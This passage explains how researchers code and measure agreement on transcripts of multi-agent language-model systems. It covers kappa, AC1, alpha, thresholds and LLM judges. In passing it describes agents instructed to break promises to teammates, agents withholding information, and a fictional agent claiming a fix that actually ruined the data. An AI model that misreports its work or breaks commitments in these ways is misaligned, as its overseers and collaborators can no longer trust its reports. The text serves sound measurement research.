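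The figures also suggest that many recoveries did not come from one agent correcting another. Groups recovered from a wrong majority in 20.7% of debates, but a minority that was right at the start contributed in only 5.8%. In the other recoveries, the agents seem to have found the right answer during the discussion, perhaps by reconsidering the question or looking at new evidence. Letting agents retrieve information cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

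Stated confidence was a poor guide to which corrections agents should accept. Agents' average confidence rose by 10.5 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points during debates that ended in a right one. By the final round, it was 89% in the wrong debates and 93% in the right ones.

### Do successful debates look different?

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. At least one error occurred in 91% of them. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures of recovery and consensus were much more common in failed debates.

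| Label | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong interpretation kept after correction | 8% | 60% |

They conclude that the groups differed more in whether they recovered from mistakes than in whether they made them. This is plausible, but part of the difference comes from the labelling. The model that labelled failed debates knew that they had failed and had instructions to explain why, whereas the model that labelled successful debates did not know the outcome and was allowed to report no errors.

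Some labels are also defined partly by the outcome. For example, agents are labelled as failing to recover after disagreement if they do not turn the disagreement into a correct final answer. A debate that ends with the right answer can hardly get this label, however badly the agents handled it.

A smaller set of debates from the same study provides a better comparison. It has 152 pairs, each with one right and one wrong debate on the same question. The model that labelled them was not told which was which, and its definition of failed recovery did not mention the right answer. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates and failed recovery in 136 of the 303 it could judge. Both were almost equally common in right and wrong debates.

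The even split could mean that knowing the outcome had inflated the earlier difference. It could also mean that the earlier comparison was between easy and hard questions, since agents may agree on correct answers to easy questions without much checking. Either way, premature consensus describes how a group reached its answer and is weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

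## How do two coders test a scheme?

Two coders test a scheme by labelling the same transcripts separately and measuring how often their labels match. They practise on other transcripts first and settle their disagreements only after the measurement. If a code is unreliable, the researchers rewrite its rules and test them again on new transcripts.

### From practice to retest

Coders must not be tested on their practice transcripts, because they will naturally agree about messages they have already discussed. In He and colleagues' study of chatbot conversations, two teachers labelled the first 200 turns together during two hours of training, then coded the remaining turns separately. Those 200 turns equal only about three of the study's 70 sessions, which averaged about 70 turns each. A study of agents would do better to take its practice transcripts from several models and tasks, so that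 coders see more of the difficult cases before the test.

The two coders often test a scheme on only part of the material, since double coding takes twice the work. Di Eugenio and colleagues had two coders label 482 utterances, or 44% of their furniture-buying conversations. They also coded features of the shopping problem, such as whether any solution was possible. Two coders labelled those features in two conversations and reached a kappa above .8, so one coder labelled them in the rest.

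During the test, the coders work from the written codebook and do not consult each other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, list common habits that break this rule, such as choosing labels by majority vote or discussing cases the instructions did not foresee. They also warn against using long-standing collaborators as coders, because people who know a study's purpose well may agree for reasons outside the codebook. A coder who meets a case the codebook doesn't cover should decide alone and note it for later.

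The researchers then calculate agreement for each code. Where a unit can have several codes, as in the sample codebook above, they treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question. He and colleagues did this and found kappas from .25 to .88. The lowest was for disagreement, which the coders confused with ordinary negative answers. Artstein and Poesio cite a similar spread from Core and Allen's test of DAMSL, where kappa was .76 for answers and .15 for commitments. A study of offers and promises would depend on the code for commitments, and an average over all the codes would hide its low agreement. In a separate chapter on agreement, Artstein recommends studying where coders differ as well as using the result to accept or reject a scheme.

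The coders adjudicate only now: they go through their disagreements and choose a final label for each. In He and colleagues' study, the first author decided every disputed turn and discussed any remaining doubts with the coders. This gave each turn one label for the main analysis, but it could not make the code for disagreement more reliable, because two new coders with the same instructions would presumably differ just as often. To improve the code, the researchers would have to write a clearer rule and test it on turns that nobody had discussed.

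### Three rounds of testing for MAST

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail, and tested it in several rounds as they built it. Some of its codes concern failures to cooperate, such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. The initial list came from reading more than 150 transcripts, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and three annotators then tested the list.

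| Round | Transcripts | Definitions | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Initial | .24 |
| 2 | 5 others | Revised after round 1 | .92 |
| 3 | 5 others | Same as in round 2 | .84 |

After the first round, the annotators changed, split, merged, added and deleted codes until they agreed about every code in all five transcripts. A high score on those five would then have meant nothing, so they scored other transcripts next. The rise in agreement from .24 to .92 is therefore good evidence that the revision helped. However, all 15 transcripts came from the pool that the initial codes were meant to describe, so this was not quite a test on new material.

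The study reports an overall kappa of .88 and describes it as agreement on 15 transcripts. But .88 is the average of rounds 2 and 3, which covered only ten of them, and the average of all three rounds is about .67. Leaving out round 1 makes sense because the definitions changed after it, but ten transcripts are few for 14 codes. If each annotator decided whether each type of failure occurred in each transcript, they made only 70 decisions each per round. Three of the codes each made up less than 3% of the failures in the collection, so the later rounds may have contained hardly any examples of them.

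The three annotators who tested the definitions had also revised them, so they may have shared unwritten rules that a fourth person would not know. MAST's codes also apply to whole transcripts, which makes agreement easier because two annotators can both record that an agent withheld information in a 15,000-line transcript while thinking of different messages.

### Working out Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two coders look for unsolicited help in 1,000 messages, with the following invented results.

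| | B marks help | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks help | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A does not | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The coders give the same label to 970 of the 1,000 messages, so their raw agreement is .970. Most of this agreement could have happened by chance. If each coder had marked a random 5% of the messages as help without reading them, they would have agreed on "help" for .05 × .05 = .0025 of the messages and on "not help" for .95 × .95 = .9025. Chance agreement is the sum, .905.

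Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (.970 − .905) / (1 − .905) = .065 / .095 = .684

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Another measure is how often the coders agree on the positives, the messages that at least one of them marked as help. Each coder marked 50 messages, 35 of which the other coder also marked, so agreement on positives is .70. The general formula, which also works when the coders mark different numbers of messages, is twice the number of messages both marked divided by the total number of marks, here 70/100. The same calculation for messages without help gives .984.

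Artstein and Poesio show algebraically why kappa and agreement on positives are so close in this example. If two coders use a rare code equally often, kappa equals their agreement on positives minus a small correction. The correction here is .015/.95, or about .016, so kappa is .700 − .016 = .684. For a rare code, kappa therefore mostly measures whether the coders pick out the same few messages.

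### Should kappa fall when a code is rare?

Now suppose help is common. Both coders mark 485 of the 1,000 messages, each marks 15 more alone, and neither marks the other 485. They still disagree about 30 messages, so raw agreement remains .970. But each coder now marks half the messages, so chance agreement is .50 and kappa is .47/.50 = .94. The difference between .94 and .68 comes entirely from prevalence, the share of messages to which the code applies.

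Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, consider it a problem that kappa depends on how common each label is. In their example, two coders decide whether each of 100 uses of "okay" accepts a proposal or only acknowledges it, and they agree on 90. Kappa is .80 if the two labels are equally common, but about −.05 if each coder labels 95 uses as acceptances. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to conclude that the coders agree substantially in both cases. They recommend also reporting twice the raw agreement minus one, which is .80 both times.

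Artstein and Poesio think the drop is justified, because coders are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart. Di Eugenio and Glass's own example supports them. In the case with the negative kappa, each coder found five acknowledgements, but they agreed on none of them. The 90 shared acceptances don't show skill, since coders who labelled almost everything as an acceptance would have got about as many.

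Kappa can fall even if the coders are equally good in both cases. For example, two coders might each find 90% of the messages that contain help, wrongly mark 1% of the others as help, and make their mistakes independently.

| Messages that really contain help | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | .80 |
| 5% | .73 |
| 1% | .42 |

When only 1% of messages contain help, more than half of each coder's marks are false alarms, because there are so many messages without help that could be marked by mistake. The low kappa is then a good reason to doubt the messages that the study will count as help, though the coders are no more careless than before. A difference in kappa between two studies with very different prevalence also doesn't show that one team coded better. If the researchers publish the full table of counts, readers can work out why a kappa is low.

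The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different solution, a coefficient called AC1, which *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* describes as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calculates this estimate by multiplying each category's share of the labels by the combined share of the other categories, adding the products and dividing by the number of categories minus one. The estimate cannot exceed .5. In the example with 5% help, it is .05 × .95 + .95 × .05 = .095, and AC1 is (.970 − .095) / (1 − .095) = .967. With 50% help, AC1 is .94, the same as kappa.

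AC1 therefore rises slightly as help becomes rarer, while kappa falls. For the coders who never agreed on an acknowledgement, AC1 would still be .89. AC1 is thus a poor choice for a study of unsolicited help, where the rare label is what matters. It is easier to defend when researchers care equally about every classification, including the negative ones.

The choice of coefficient can also change which coders seem to agree best. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* covers four pairs of clinicians who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder. One pair had a lower kappa than another (.600 against .737) but a higher AC1 (.840 against .820). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable, so the usual verbal scale for kappa does not apply to AC1. Researchers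 should choose a coefficient before they see the results, or they may be tempted to report whichever is higher.

### How precise is the result?

A kappa from 1,000 messages is an estimate, and another 1,000 would give a somewhat different value. A simple formula for its standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

standard error ≈ √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of messages] / (1 − chance agreement)

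= √(.970 × .030 / 1,000) / .095 ≈ .057

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from .57 to .80. With only 200 messages in the same proportions, both coders would mark the same seven, each would mark three more alone, and neither would mark the other 187. Kappa would still be .684, but the interval would run from about .44 to .93, which is compatible with both mediocre and excellent coding.

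Some studies instead report that agreement is significantly better than chance. Artstein and Poesio note that Cohen himself thought this trivial, because anyone using a coding scheme expects much higher agreement.

The formula also assumes that messages are independent, but messages from the same run are not. Suppose an agent spends a run repairing a file in small steps and reports each one. If the coders disagree about whether the file belonged to a teammate, they may disagree about 20 messages for a single reason. A standard correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of messages from each run and r is the correlation between messages in the same run. With 20 runs of 50 messages and a correlation of only .05, the variance is 3.45 times as large. The 1,000 messages then provide about as much information as 290 independent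 ones, and the interval widens to between .48 and .89.

Researchers who do not know the correlation can use a bootstrap. They draw 20 runs at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and calculate kappa for all the messages in those runs. They repeat this several thousand times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the values. It is important to draw whole runs rather than single messages. He et al. took a similar precaution when they compared sessions of learners who made more progress with sessions of learners who made less. Their 70 sessions came from only 12 students, so in the statistical test they shuffled students between the groups and kept each student's sessions together.

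It is usually better to sample a few messages from each of many runs than the same total number from only a few runs. However, sampling saves less work than it seems to, because a coder still has to read all the earlier messages in a run to check for a request. Coding 20 messages from the end of a run may take nearly as long as coding the whole run.

### Finding enough examples of a rare code

Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in text analysis, that a sample should contain enough cases of each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. In the invented example, the coders would agree by chance on only 2.5 cases of help in 1,000 messages, so they would need 2,000 messages. If help occurred in 1% of messages, they would need 50,000, which hardly any project could code twice.

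Researchers can instead search for messages likely to contain the code and include more of them in the sample. For unsolicited help, they might flag every message sent shortly after an agent edited a teammate's file. They also need to sample unflagged messages, or they won't know how well coders agree on the help that the search missed. In the following invented example, the coders label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged messages in mixed order, without knowing which are which.

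| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the whole collection | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Messages coded twice | 500 | 500 |
| Both coders mark help | 150 | 1 |
| Only coder A marks help | 25 | 4 |
| Only coder B marks help | 25 | 4 |
| Neither marks help | 300 | 491 |

If the researchers pool the 1,000 messages without weighting them, kappa is .80. But each coder marked 18% of this sample as help, a far higher share than in the full collection. Each flagged message represents four messages in the collection, and each unflagged one represents 36. With these weights, the estimated prevalence of help is 4.4% and kappa is .71. The drop is largely due to the eight disagreements about unflagged messages, which represent 288 messages in the collection. Because the weighted kappa depends so heavily on these few messages, it is less certain than the pooled one, and the researchers should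 report both.

### More coders and partial disagreements

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders. With three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which uses the proportion of coder pairs that agree on each unit. If two of three coders mark a message as help, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that message is .33.

Fleiss' kappa also estimates chance agreement differently, from all the coders' labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own rate. This matters if one coder uses a label much more often than another. In another of Di Eugenio and Glass's examples, two coders agree on 65 of 100 labels, but one labels 75 as acceptances and the other only 40. Cohen's kappa is .42 and the pooled version is .27. Cohen's is higher because coders whose rates differ this much would agree less often by chance. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled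 version for judging whether other people could repeat the coding, while Di Eugenio and Glass want researchers to report both. The two are usually close, and in the worked example they are identical because each coder marked 50 messages.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of why teams of agents fail, four expert annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only .398 on one dimension, grounding. Typical grounding failures included stating wrong counts without confirmation and assuming that a mapping was correct without checking it. The study also calculated Cohen's kappa for each of the six pairs of annotators, and the averages closely matched the Fleiss values. Pairwise values can reveal that one coder differs from all the others and needs more training. Gwet warns in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula in widely used statistics software is invalid,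 which is another reason to calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole runs.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of coders and with missing labels, which helps when several people each code only some of the transcripts. Because it is calculated from disagreement (1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance), researchers can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. In role negotiation, for example, confusing an acceptance with a refusal is more serious than confusing a refusal with a counter-proposal.

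In Artstein and Poesio's illustration, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, and agree on 88. Kappa is .80. If confusing a check with either of the other labels counts as half a disagreement, alpha is .82. The difference is small here, but other weights would give other values, and the right weights are rarely obvious. Researchers therefore need to choose the weights before they compare the labels.

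### When coders divide messages differently

All these coefficients assume that the coders label the same units, but one coder may divide a message where the other does not. Researchers can avoid this by having one person or program divide all the messages first, as Eichhorn and colleagues did with a language model. This makes the labels comparable but leaves the division untested, so it is worth having both coders divide a sample of messages separately.

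Two coders can treat every possible boundary as a yes-or-no question and calculate kappa, but this penalizes near misses heavily. Artstein and Poesio imagine two coders who agree that a text of 50 utterances has two parts but place the break one utterance apart. They disagree at two places, and their kappa is .65. Two other coders divide the same text into many small units and disagree at six places, yet their kappa is .75, because boundaries are much more common, which lowers chance agreement.

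Alpha-U, a version of Krippendorff's alpha, takes account of how much the coders' units, the stretches of text they mark, overlap. Suppose coder A marks words 11 to 20 of a message as an offer of help and coder B marks words 13 to 24. Two words belong only to A's unit and four only to B's, so the disagreement is 2² + 4² = 20. If B had marked no offer, the disagreement would be 10² = 100. Alpha-U does not allow one coder's units to overlap, so it suits a scheme in which each stretch of text has one function. Fort, in *Manual Annotation in NLP*, also points to gamma, a later method by Mathet and colleagues (2015) that both matches up the coders' units and measures their agreement.

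Coders who link each reply to an earlier proposal also need a rule for deciding when two links match. One coder may link an acceptance to a single sentence and the other to the whole message containing it. Di Eugenio and colleagues generally counted such links as the same. A stricter rule would have lowered agreement even where both coders understood which proposal the speaker had accepted.

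## How much agreement is enough?

How much agreement a study needs depends on how common the behaviour is and how large a difference the researchers hope to find. The usual thresholds for kappa are conventions, and no single value is high enough for every study.

### Where the thresholds come from

Most researchers who describe a kappa value in words use a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977).

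| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to .20 | Slight |
| .21 to .40 | Fair |
| .41 to .60 | Moderate |
| .61 to .80 | Substantial |
| .81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans. Kappa is about .21 and .30, which the scale calls "fair" even though the neurologists disagreed on more than half the patients in each city.

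The statistician Douglas Altman later adapted the scale, calling .61 to .80 "good" and anything higher "very good". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints the two versions side by side but warns that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment.

The other common thresholds, .800 and .667, come from Krippendorff and apply to his alpha. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, an ATLAS.ti software manual, reports his guidance that researchers can usually treat data as reliable at .800 or above and should reject data below .667. They should be stricter if someone's life may depend on the result. An alpha of .800 means that coders disagree one fifth as much as they would by chance, and .667 means one third as much.

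Krippendorff's standard is much stricter than Landis and Koch's. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) called an alpha of .76 "a modest degree of reliability", though it would count as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The alpha came from five people who rated 40 newspaper articles, on a four-point scale, for how competitive a political candidate seemed. It was calculated so that ratings close together on the scale counted as a small disagreement. If every disagreement counts equally, alpha for the same ratings is .48. A threshold therefore means little unless researchers also report how they weighted disagreements.

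Hayes and Krippendorff also estimated the chance that alpha would fall below a chosen minimum if the raters coded all the material. It was about 1% for a minimum of .70 and 95% for a minimum of .80. The same reasoning applies to the two invented coders of unsolicited help described earlier. Their kappa of .684, with a standard error of .057, passes the .667 threshold, but there is a nearly 40% chance that it would fall below the threshold if they coded all the material.

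### How studies misquote the scale

Heo and colleagues reported that all their kappas for the kitchen game exceeded "the conventional 0.70 threshold for substantial agreement", and cited Landis and Koch. Landis and Koch's scale has no boundary at .70, and its "substantial" range starts at .61. The mistake is harmless here because the kappas exceed both thresholds, but it could lead readers to believe that .70 has a statistical justification.

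The misquotation changes a label in *The Collaboration Tax*, which describes the four experts' agreement on grounding, .398, as "moderate" and gives .40 as the start of that band. Landis and Koch's band starts at .41, so .398 is only "fair". The difference is trivial in itself, but the main text then summarises agreement on all four codes as "moderate to substantial". A reader who sees only this summary will not learn that agreement was much lower on grounding than on the other codes.

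### What recent studies report

For *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems that carry out tasks on the web. Three annotators separately marked each run for four symptoms, any number of which could apply.

| Study | What the coders judged | Coders | Units | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Whether a message directs the repair at Player 2 | 2 people | Messages in 81 games | Cohen's kappa | .89 |
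| | Whether it describes, instructs or appeals to norms | | | | .74 |
| | Whose plan it changes | | | | .81 |
| El Kandoussi | Six flags | 2 language models | 13,786 messages | Cohen's kappa | .70 to .94 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Whether every claim is grounded | 4 experts | 100 conversations | Fleiss' kappa | .398 |
| | Three other codes | | | | .567 to .694 |
| Luan and colleagues | Repeated or stalled progress | 3 people | 536 failed runs | Fleiss' kappa | .374 |
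| | Mismatch between plan, action and outcome | | | | .688 |
| | Broken task constraint | | | | .696 |
| | Unresolved problem during the run | | | | .718 |

If .667 were a strict minimum, the kitchen study and the two language models would pass on every code, while the other two studies would each fail on at least one.

The values in the table depend on the material as well as the coders, so they don't rank the teams by skill. In Luan and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators gave the same answer 94% of the time about broken constraints and 86% of the time about unresolved problems, yet kappa was slightly lower for broken constraints. Annotators were more likely to agree by chance on broken constraints, which the final labels mark in 439 of the 536 runs, than on unresolved problems, which they mark in 289.

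### Which codes are hardest?

Coders agree best when a single message contains everything they need to code it. El Kandoussi's two models reached .94 agreement on whether a message had fewer than 15 words and nothing of substance. Deciding whether a kitchen message blamed Player 2 was nearly as easy, because the agents had to address a teammate by name.

Grounding is much harder to code because an expert has to trace every claim in a conversation to something that one of the agents could see, and a single invented detail changes the label for the whole conversation. *The Collaboration Tax* attributes the low agreement to the experts' different thresholds for what to count in long transcripts. All six pairs of experts had a kappa below .50, so the low agreement was not due to one careless expert.

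To label stalled progress, annotators must judge when an agent should have given up, and they can easily differ. Under Luan and colleagues' rule, an agent is stalled only if it repeats itself after it is clear from the run that its plan cannot work. One justified retry doesn't count, nor does a retry with new information. A fourth annotator, who reviewed everything and decided the final labels, added 86 cases that none of the first three had marked, so nearly a third of the 288 final cases depend on one person's reading.

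In the kitchen game, the two coders disagreed mostly about messages that both describe and request, such as "the pot is jammed, can you take over". These disagreements matter because the study's own example of a complete correction has that form, and because its main conclusion, about messages that combine blame with a description, depends on the same code. Heo and colleagues argue that the differences between faults are too large for coding errors to reverse their order. That is plausible for the Disruptor, whose teams sent such messages much less often than the others. It is less convincing for the gap between the Misallocator (54% of games) and the Reneger (61%), which could easily arise by chance in 90 games each. With two separate yes-or-no codes, one for describing and one for instructing, the coders would not have had to choose between them.

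Unsolicited help will probably be hard to code for the same reason as grounding: missing one request anywhere earlier in the run changes the label. Error correction is more like stalled progress, because the coder has to know the state of the work at that moment. It would help if coders recorded the message that contains the request or the log entry that shows the fault, so that researchers could see whether two coders interpreted the same evidence differently or one of them overlooked it.

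### What coding errors do to a count

Kappa measures how often coders agree, but a finding depends on how often they are right. Two figures describe this: sensitivity, the share of real events that a coder marks, and specificity, the share of other messages that the coder leaves unmarked.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages contain unsolicited help, and a coder has a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .98. The coder would correctly mark .80 × 20 = 16 messages as help and wrongly mark .02 × 980 = 19.6, or about 20. The study would report about 36 cases of help, and more than half of them would be false. With the same coder, the share of false cases would be much smaller if help were common.

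| Messages in 1,000 that contain help | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for research on emergent cooperation, because agents that never helped one another would appear to have done so 20 times.

A specificity of .98 is not unusually poor. Heo and colleagues wrote an automatic rule to detect when Player 2 said one thing and did another. It flagged 1.8% of the relevant steps even when Player 2 had not been told to misbehave. Some of these may have been real but unintended mismatches, since cooperative agents also change their minds. But a study that counted every flagged step as a broken promise would have the same problem as the coder in the example.

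If two coders were each as accurate as the one in the example and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on more than 95% of the 1,000 messages, but their kappa would be only about .35.

Errors also distort comparisons. If one group of agents helps 20 times per 1,000 messages and another helps 10 times, the coder will report about 36 and 28 cases. The first group helps twice as often but appears to help less than a third more. Errors can also create a false difference if they are more common in one group. Suppose both groups help 20 times, but one uses a friendlier style that lowers the coder's specificity to .96. The coder will then report about 36 cases in one group and 55 in the other. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), who studied the .8 threshold for data used in computational linguistics, found that patterned disagreement does more harm than random noise. A high kappa over a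 whole study therefore does little to rule out a false difference if the coders' mistakes cluster in one condition.

### Correcting the rate

If researchers know a coder's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (coded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (.0356 + .98 − 1) / (.80 + .98 − 1) = .0156 / .78 = .02

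This recovers the 20 real cases in 1,000 messages. But when a behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate greatly. Researchers who assumed a specificity of .97 would estimate 7 cases, and those who assumed .99 would estimate 32. Narrowing that range takes a lot of data. Even a check on 600 messages that contain no help would establish only that specificity was probably between .97 and .99. Researchers would also need separate checks for each model or condition, because error rates may differ.

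The formula corrects the total but does not identify which marked messages are false cases. With only 36 marked messages, it is often better to reread them all against the log and remove the false ones. Rereading them does not find the four cases the coder missed, which are among the 964 unmarked messages. A random sample of 100 unmarked messages would include none of the four about two times in three.

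Researchers can also count an event only if both coders mark it. In the example, this would leave about 13 real cases and, on average, less than one false case, if the coders make mistakes independently. This rule does not remove an error that both coders make, such as the one El Kandoussi's two models made about messages addressed to everyone.

### Why a rare code needs a stricter standard

Suppose coders find 80% of the messages that contain help, and researchers want at least 90% of the messages coded as help to actually contain it. If half of all messages contain help, the coders can wrongly mark at most about one in 11 of the others. If only 2% contain help, they can wrongly mark at most about one in 550.

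The required kappa is also higher for the rare behaviour. Two equally accurate coders who make independent errors would reach this standard at a kappa of about .51 for the common behaviour and .72 for the rare one. A "moderate" kappa would therefore be enough for the common behaviour, while one in the lower half of the "substantial" band would be too low for the rare one. Researchers could start with the finding they hope to make, work out how many false cases it could include and still hold, and set the required agreement for each code before they begin.

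### Reliable codes can measure the wrong thing

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means a coder gives the same labels when coding the material again. Replicability means different coders who follow the same instructions give the same labels. Accuracy means the labels match a trusted standard. Replicability is weaker evidence than accuracy, but researchers usually settle for it because they seldom have a trusted standard, except perhaps for a small sample.

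El Kandoussi's study shows how far agreement between coders can differ from agreement with an outside check. He compared the human coder's labels with those from Gemini, one of the two models. The values below exclude messages addressed to everyone.

| Flag | Kappa between the two models | Kappa between the person and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the missing agent | .86 | .63 |
| Comment on the conversation | .77 | .56 |
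| Agreement with a named agent | .70 | .69 |
| Task assigned to a named agent | .71 | .80 |

The models agreed with each other about responses to the missing agent much more than Gemini agreed with the person. However, the .63 for Gemini and the person is very uncertain, because the study found only 166 such responses in 13,786 messages, so the 609 messages the person read would contain about seven. The person could also be wrong. Even so, anyone who saw only the first column would have thought this code was one of the study's most trustworthy.

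Accurate labels are not enough if the definition is wrong. If a codebook defined help as any message containing "happy to help", coders would agree almost perfectly and every label would be correct by that definition, but the study would count empty offers and miss unannounced repairs. Researchers may drift towards such definitions while trying to raise kappa. They might replace "serves another agent's task" with "edits a file that another agent created", which is easier to check. The new code would count an edit that ruins a teammate's file as help, but not a message that sends a teammate missing data.

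One way to test a code's validity is to apply it where the behaviour cannot occur. El Kandoussi found no responses to a missing agent in the groups of eight Llama copies, where no agent was missing. This result is reassuring, but his filter kept only messages that mentioned the withdrawn model or used words about absence. It would have removed most false cases from those groups anyway.

Researchers can also instruct an agent to show the behaviour and check whether the code detects it. Heo and colleagues' rule for broken promises flagged 29% of the relevant steps when Player 2 had instructions to break its word, and 1.8% when it had no such instructions. The rule did not use Player 2's hidden instructions, so the difference is good evidence that it measures broken promises. A similar test for unsolicited help should include agents that write warmly but do nothing, and agents that help without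 mentioning it.

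## Can language models do the coding?

Language models can do much of the coding, but people must still check each code, because two models can agree on a label and both be wrong. Models do best when a short passage is enough to decide the label, and worst when they have to track something through a long transcript. Researchers use them mainly because they are cheap. El Kandoussi paid about $200 for two models to label 13,786 group-chat messages, which is less than a cent per message for each model.

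### Setting up an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model used as a coder. The researcher sends it a prompt containing the codebook, the unit to label and whatever earlier messages a human coder would need. The prompt also specifies the answer format, for example "present", "absent" or "uncertain" for each code, so that a program can collect the labels.

A detailed codebook helps models as well as people. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when a user pushes them, six models labelled 198 transcripts. Their agreement with the author's labels (kappa) ranged from .84 to .91 with the codebook, compared with .68 to .81 with an earlier set of marker rules. The same person wrote the codebook and the labels, so the result shows that models can follow one person's rules. Other people might still read the transcripts differently.

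The prompt should also require evidence. Pitre and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna label debates without telling it how they ended. The model had to name the round and the agents involved and quote the transcript word for word, and the researchers then checked that the quotations appeared in the transcript. This catches made-up quotations but not misread ones. In the fictional Lapland transcript, "Good catch, fixed!" would pass the check, but the change it refers to ruined the data.

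Unsolicited help is especially hard to code because the label depends on the absence of a request, which a judge cannot quote as evidence. One solution is to have a program collect every earlier message that the helper could have read, then ask the judge separately whether each one contains a request for that help, so that the judge doesn't have to search the whole run at once.

Researchers should hide outcomes and model names from the judge, as they would from a human coder. They should also run the judge more than once, because even one model's labels are not fully stable. When Pitre and colleagues labelled premature consensus twice with nearly identical definitions, the two runs agreed on 81% of debates, with a kappa of only .62.

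Many studies use two judges from different companies, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Researchers can then keep only the labels that both judges assigned (the intersection) or all the labels that either assigned (the union). In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of which contain help, two coders who made independent mistakes agreed on about 13 real cases and almost no false ones. The union of their labels would contain about 19 real cases and 39 false ones. The intersection therefore suits a study meant to show that a behaviour occurs at all, while the union works better as a list of candidates for a person to read.

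### What a person found in the group chat

El Kandoussi used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. For his main results he counted only the codes that both judges assigned, and he then repeated the analysis with the codes that either assigned. The main comparison, between groups of different models and groups of identical ones, gave similar results both times.

A human coder also labelled 609 messages, which El Kandoussi had drawn at random in proportion to the size of each series and each agent's share of the messages. This is how El Kandoussi discovered the mistake mentioned earlier, in which the judges counted messages naming every agent as attempts to cover for the crashed one. Comparing the judges with each other had not exposed the mistake. Comparing the intersection of their labels with the union could not have, because a label that both judges assign appears in the intersection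 as well as the union. El Kandoussi then wrote a rule that removed these messages from the count.

This check was valuable, but its agreement figures are weaker than they look. Only one person coded the messages, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The reported mean kappa of .73 compares that person with Gemini alone, after the rule had removed the known errors. The study gives no such figure for Claude or for the intersection, on which its findings depend. It also used the same 609 human-coded messages to find the error and to measure agreement after removing it, so a new sample would have been a fairer test of the repaired labels.

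The mean also covers six flags that vary widely in difficulty. The person and Gemini reached .93 on whether a message was short and empty, and without that flag the mean falls to .69.

### Labels that depend on a long transcript

Pitre and colleagues tested whether several models could label whole failed debates in a single step, using the taxonomy of communication failures. Results varied widely between models and between labels. The models sometimes recognised broad categories, such as a failure to recover from an error, but did poorly on the detailed ones. They had particular trouble attributing a failure to a specific turn and deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake, which is what a coder of error correction has to do.

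The researchers got much better labels by dividing the work into steps. A model first summarised each debate on a card that listed the errors in each round. It then wrote three to eight short descriptions of what went wrong, each with evidence, and matched them to the taxonomy or left them unmatched. Three people had separately labelled 200 failed debates and settled their differences. Against their labels, the stepwise method scored an F1 of .91 on the broad categories and .84 on the detailed ones. (F1 is the same calculation as agreement on positives, with the human labels in place of the second coder.) Common labels dominate these pooled scores, so the method could do badly on a rare label without lowering them much.

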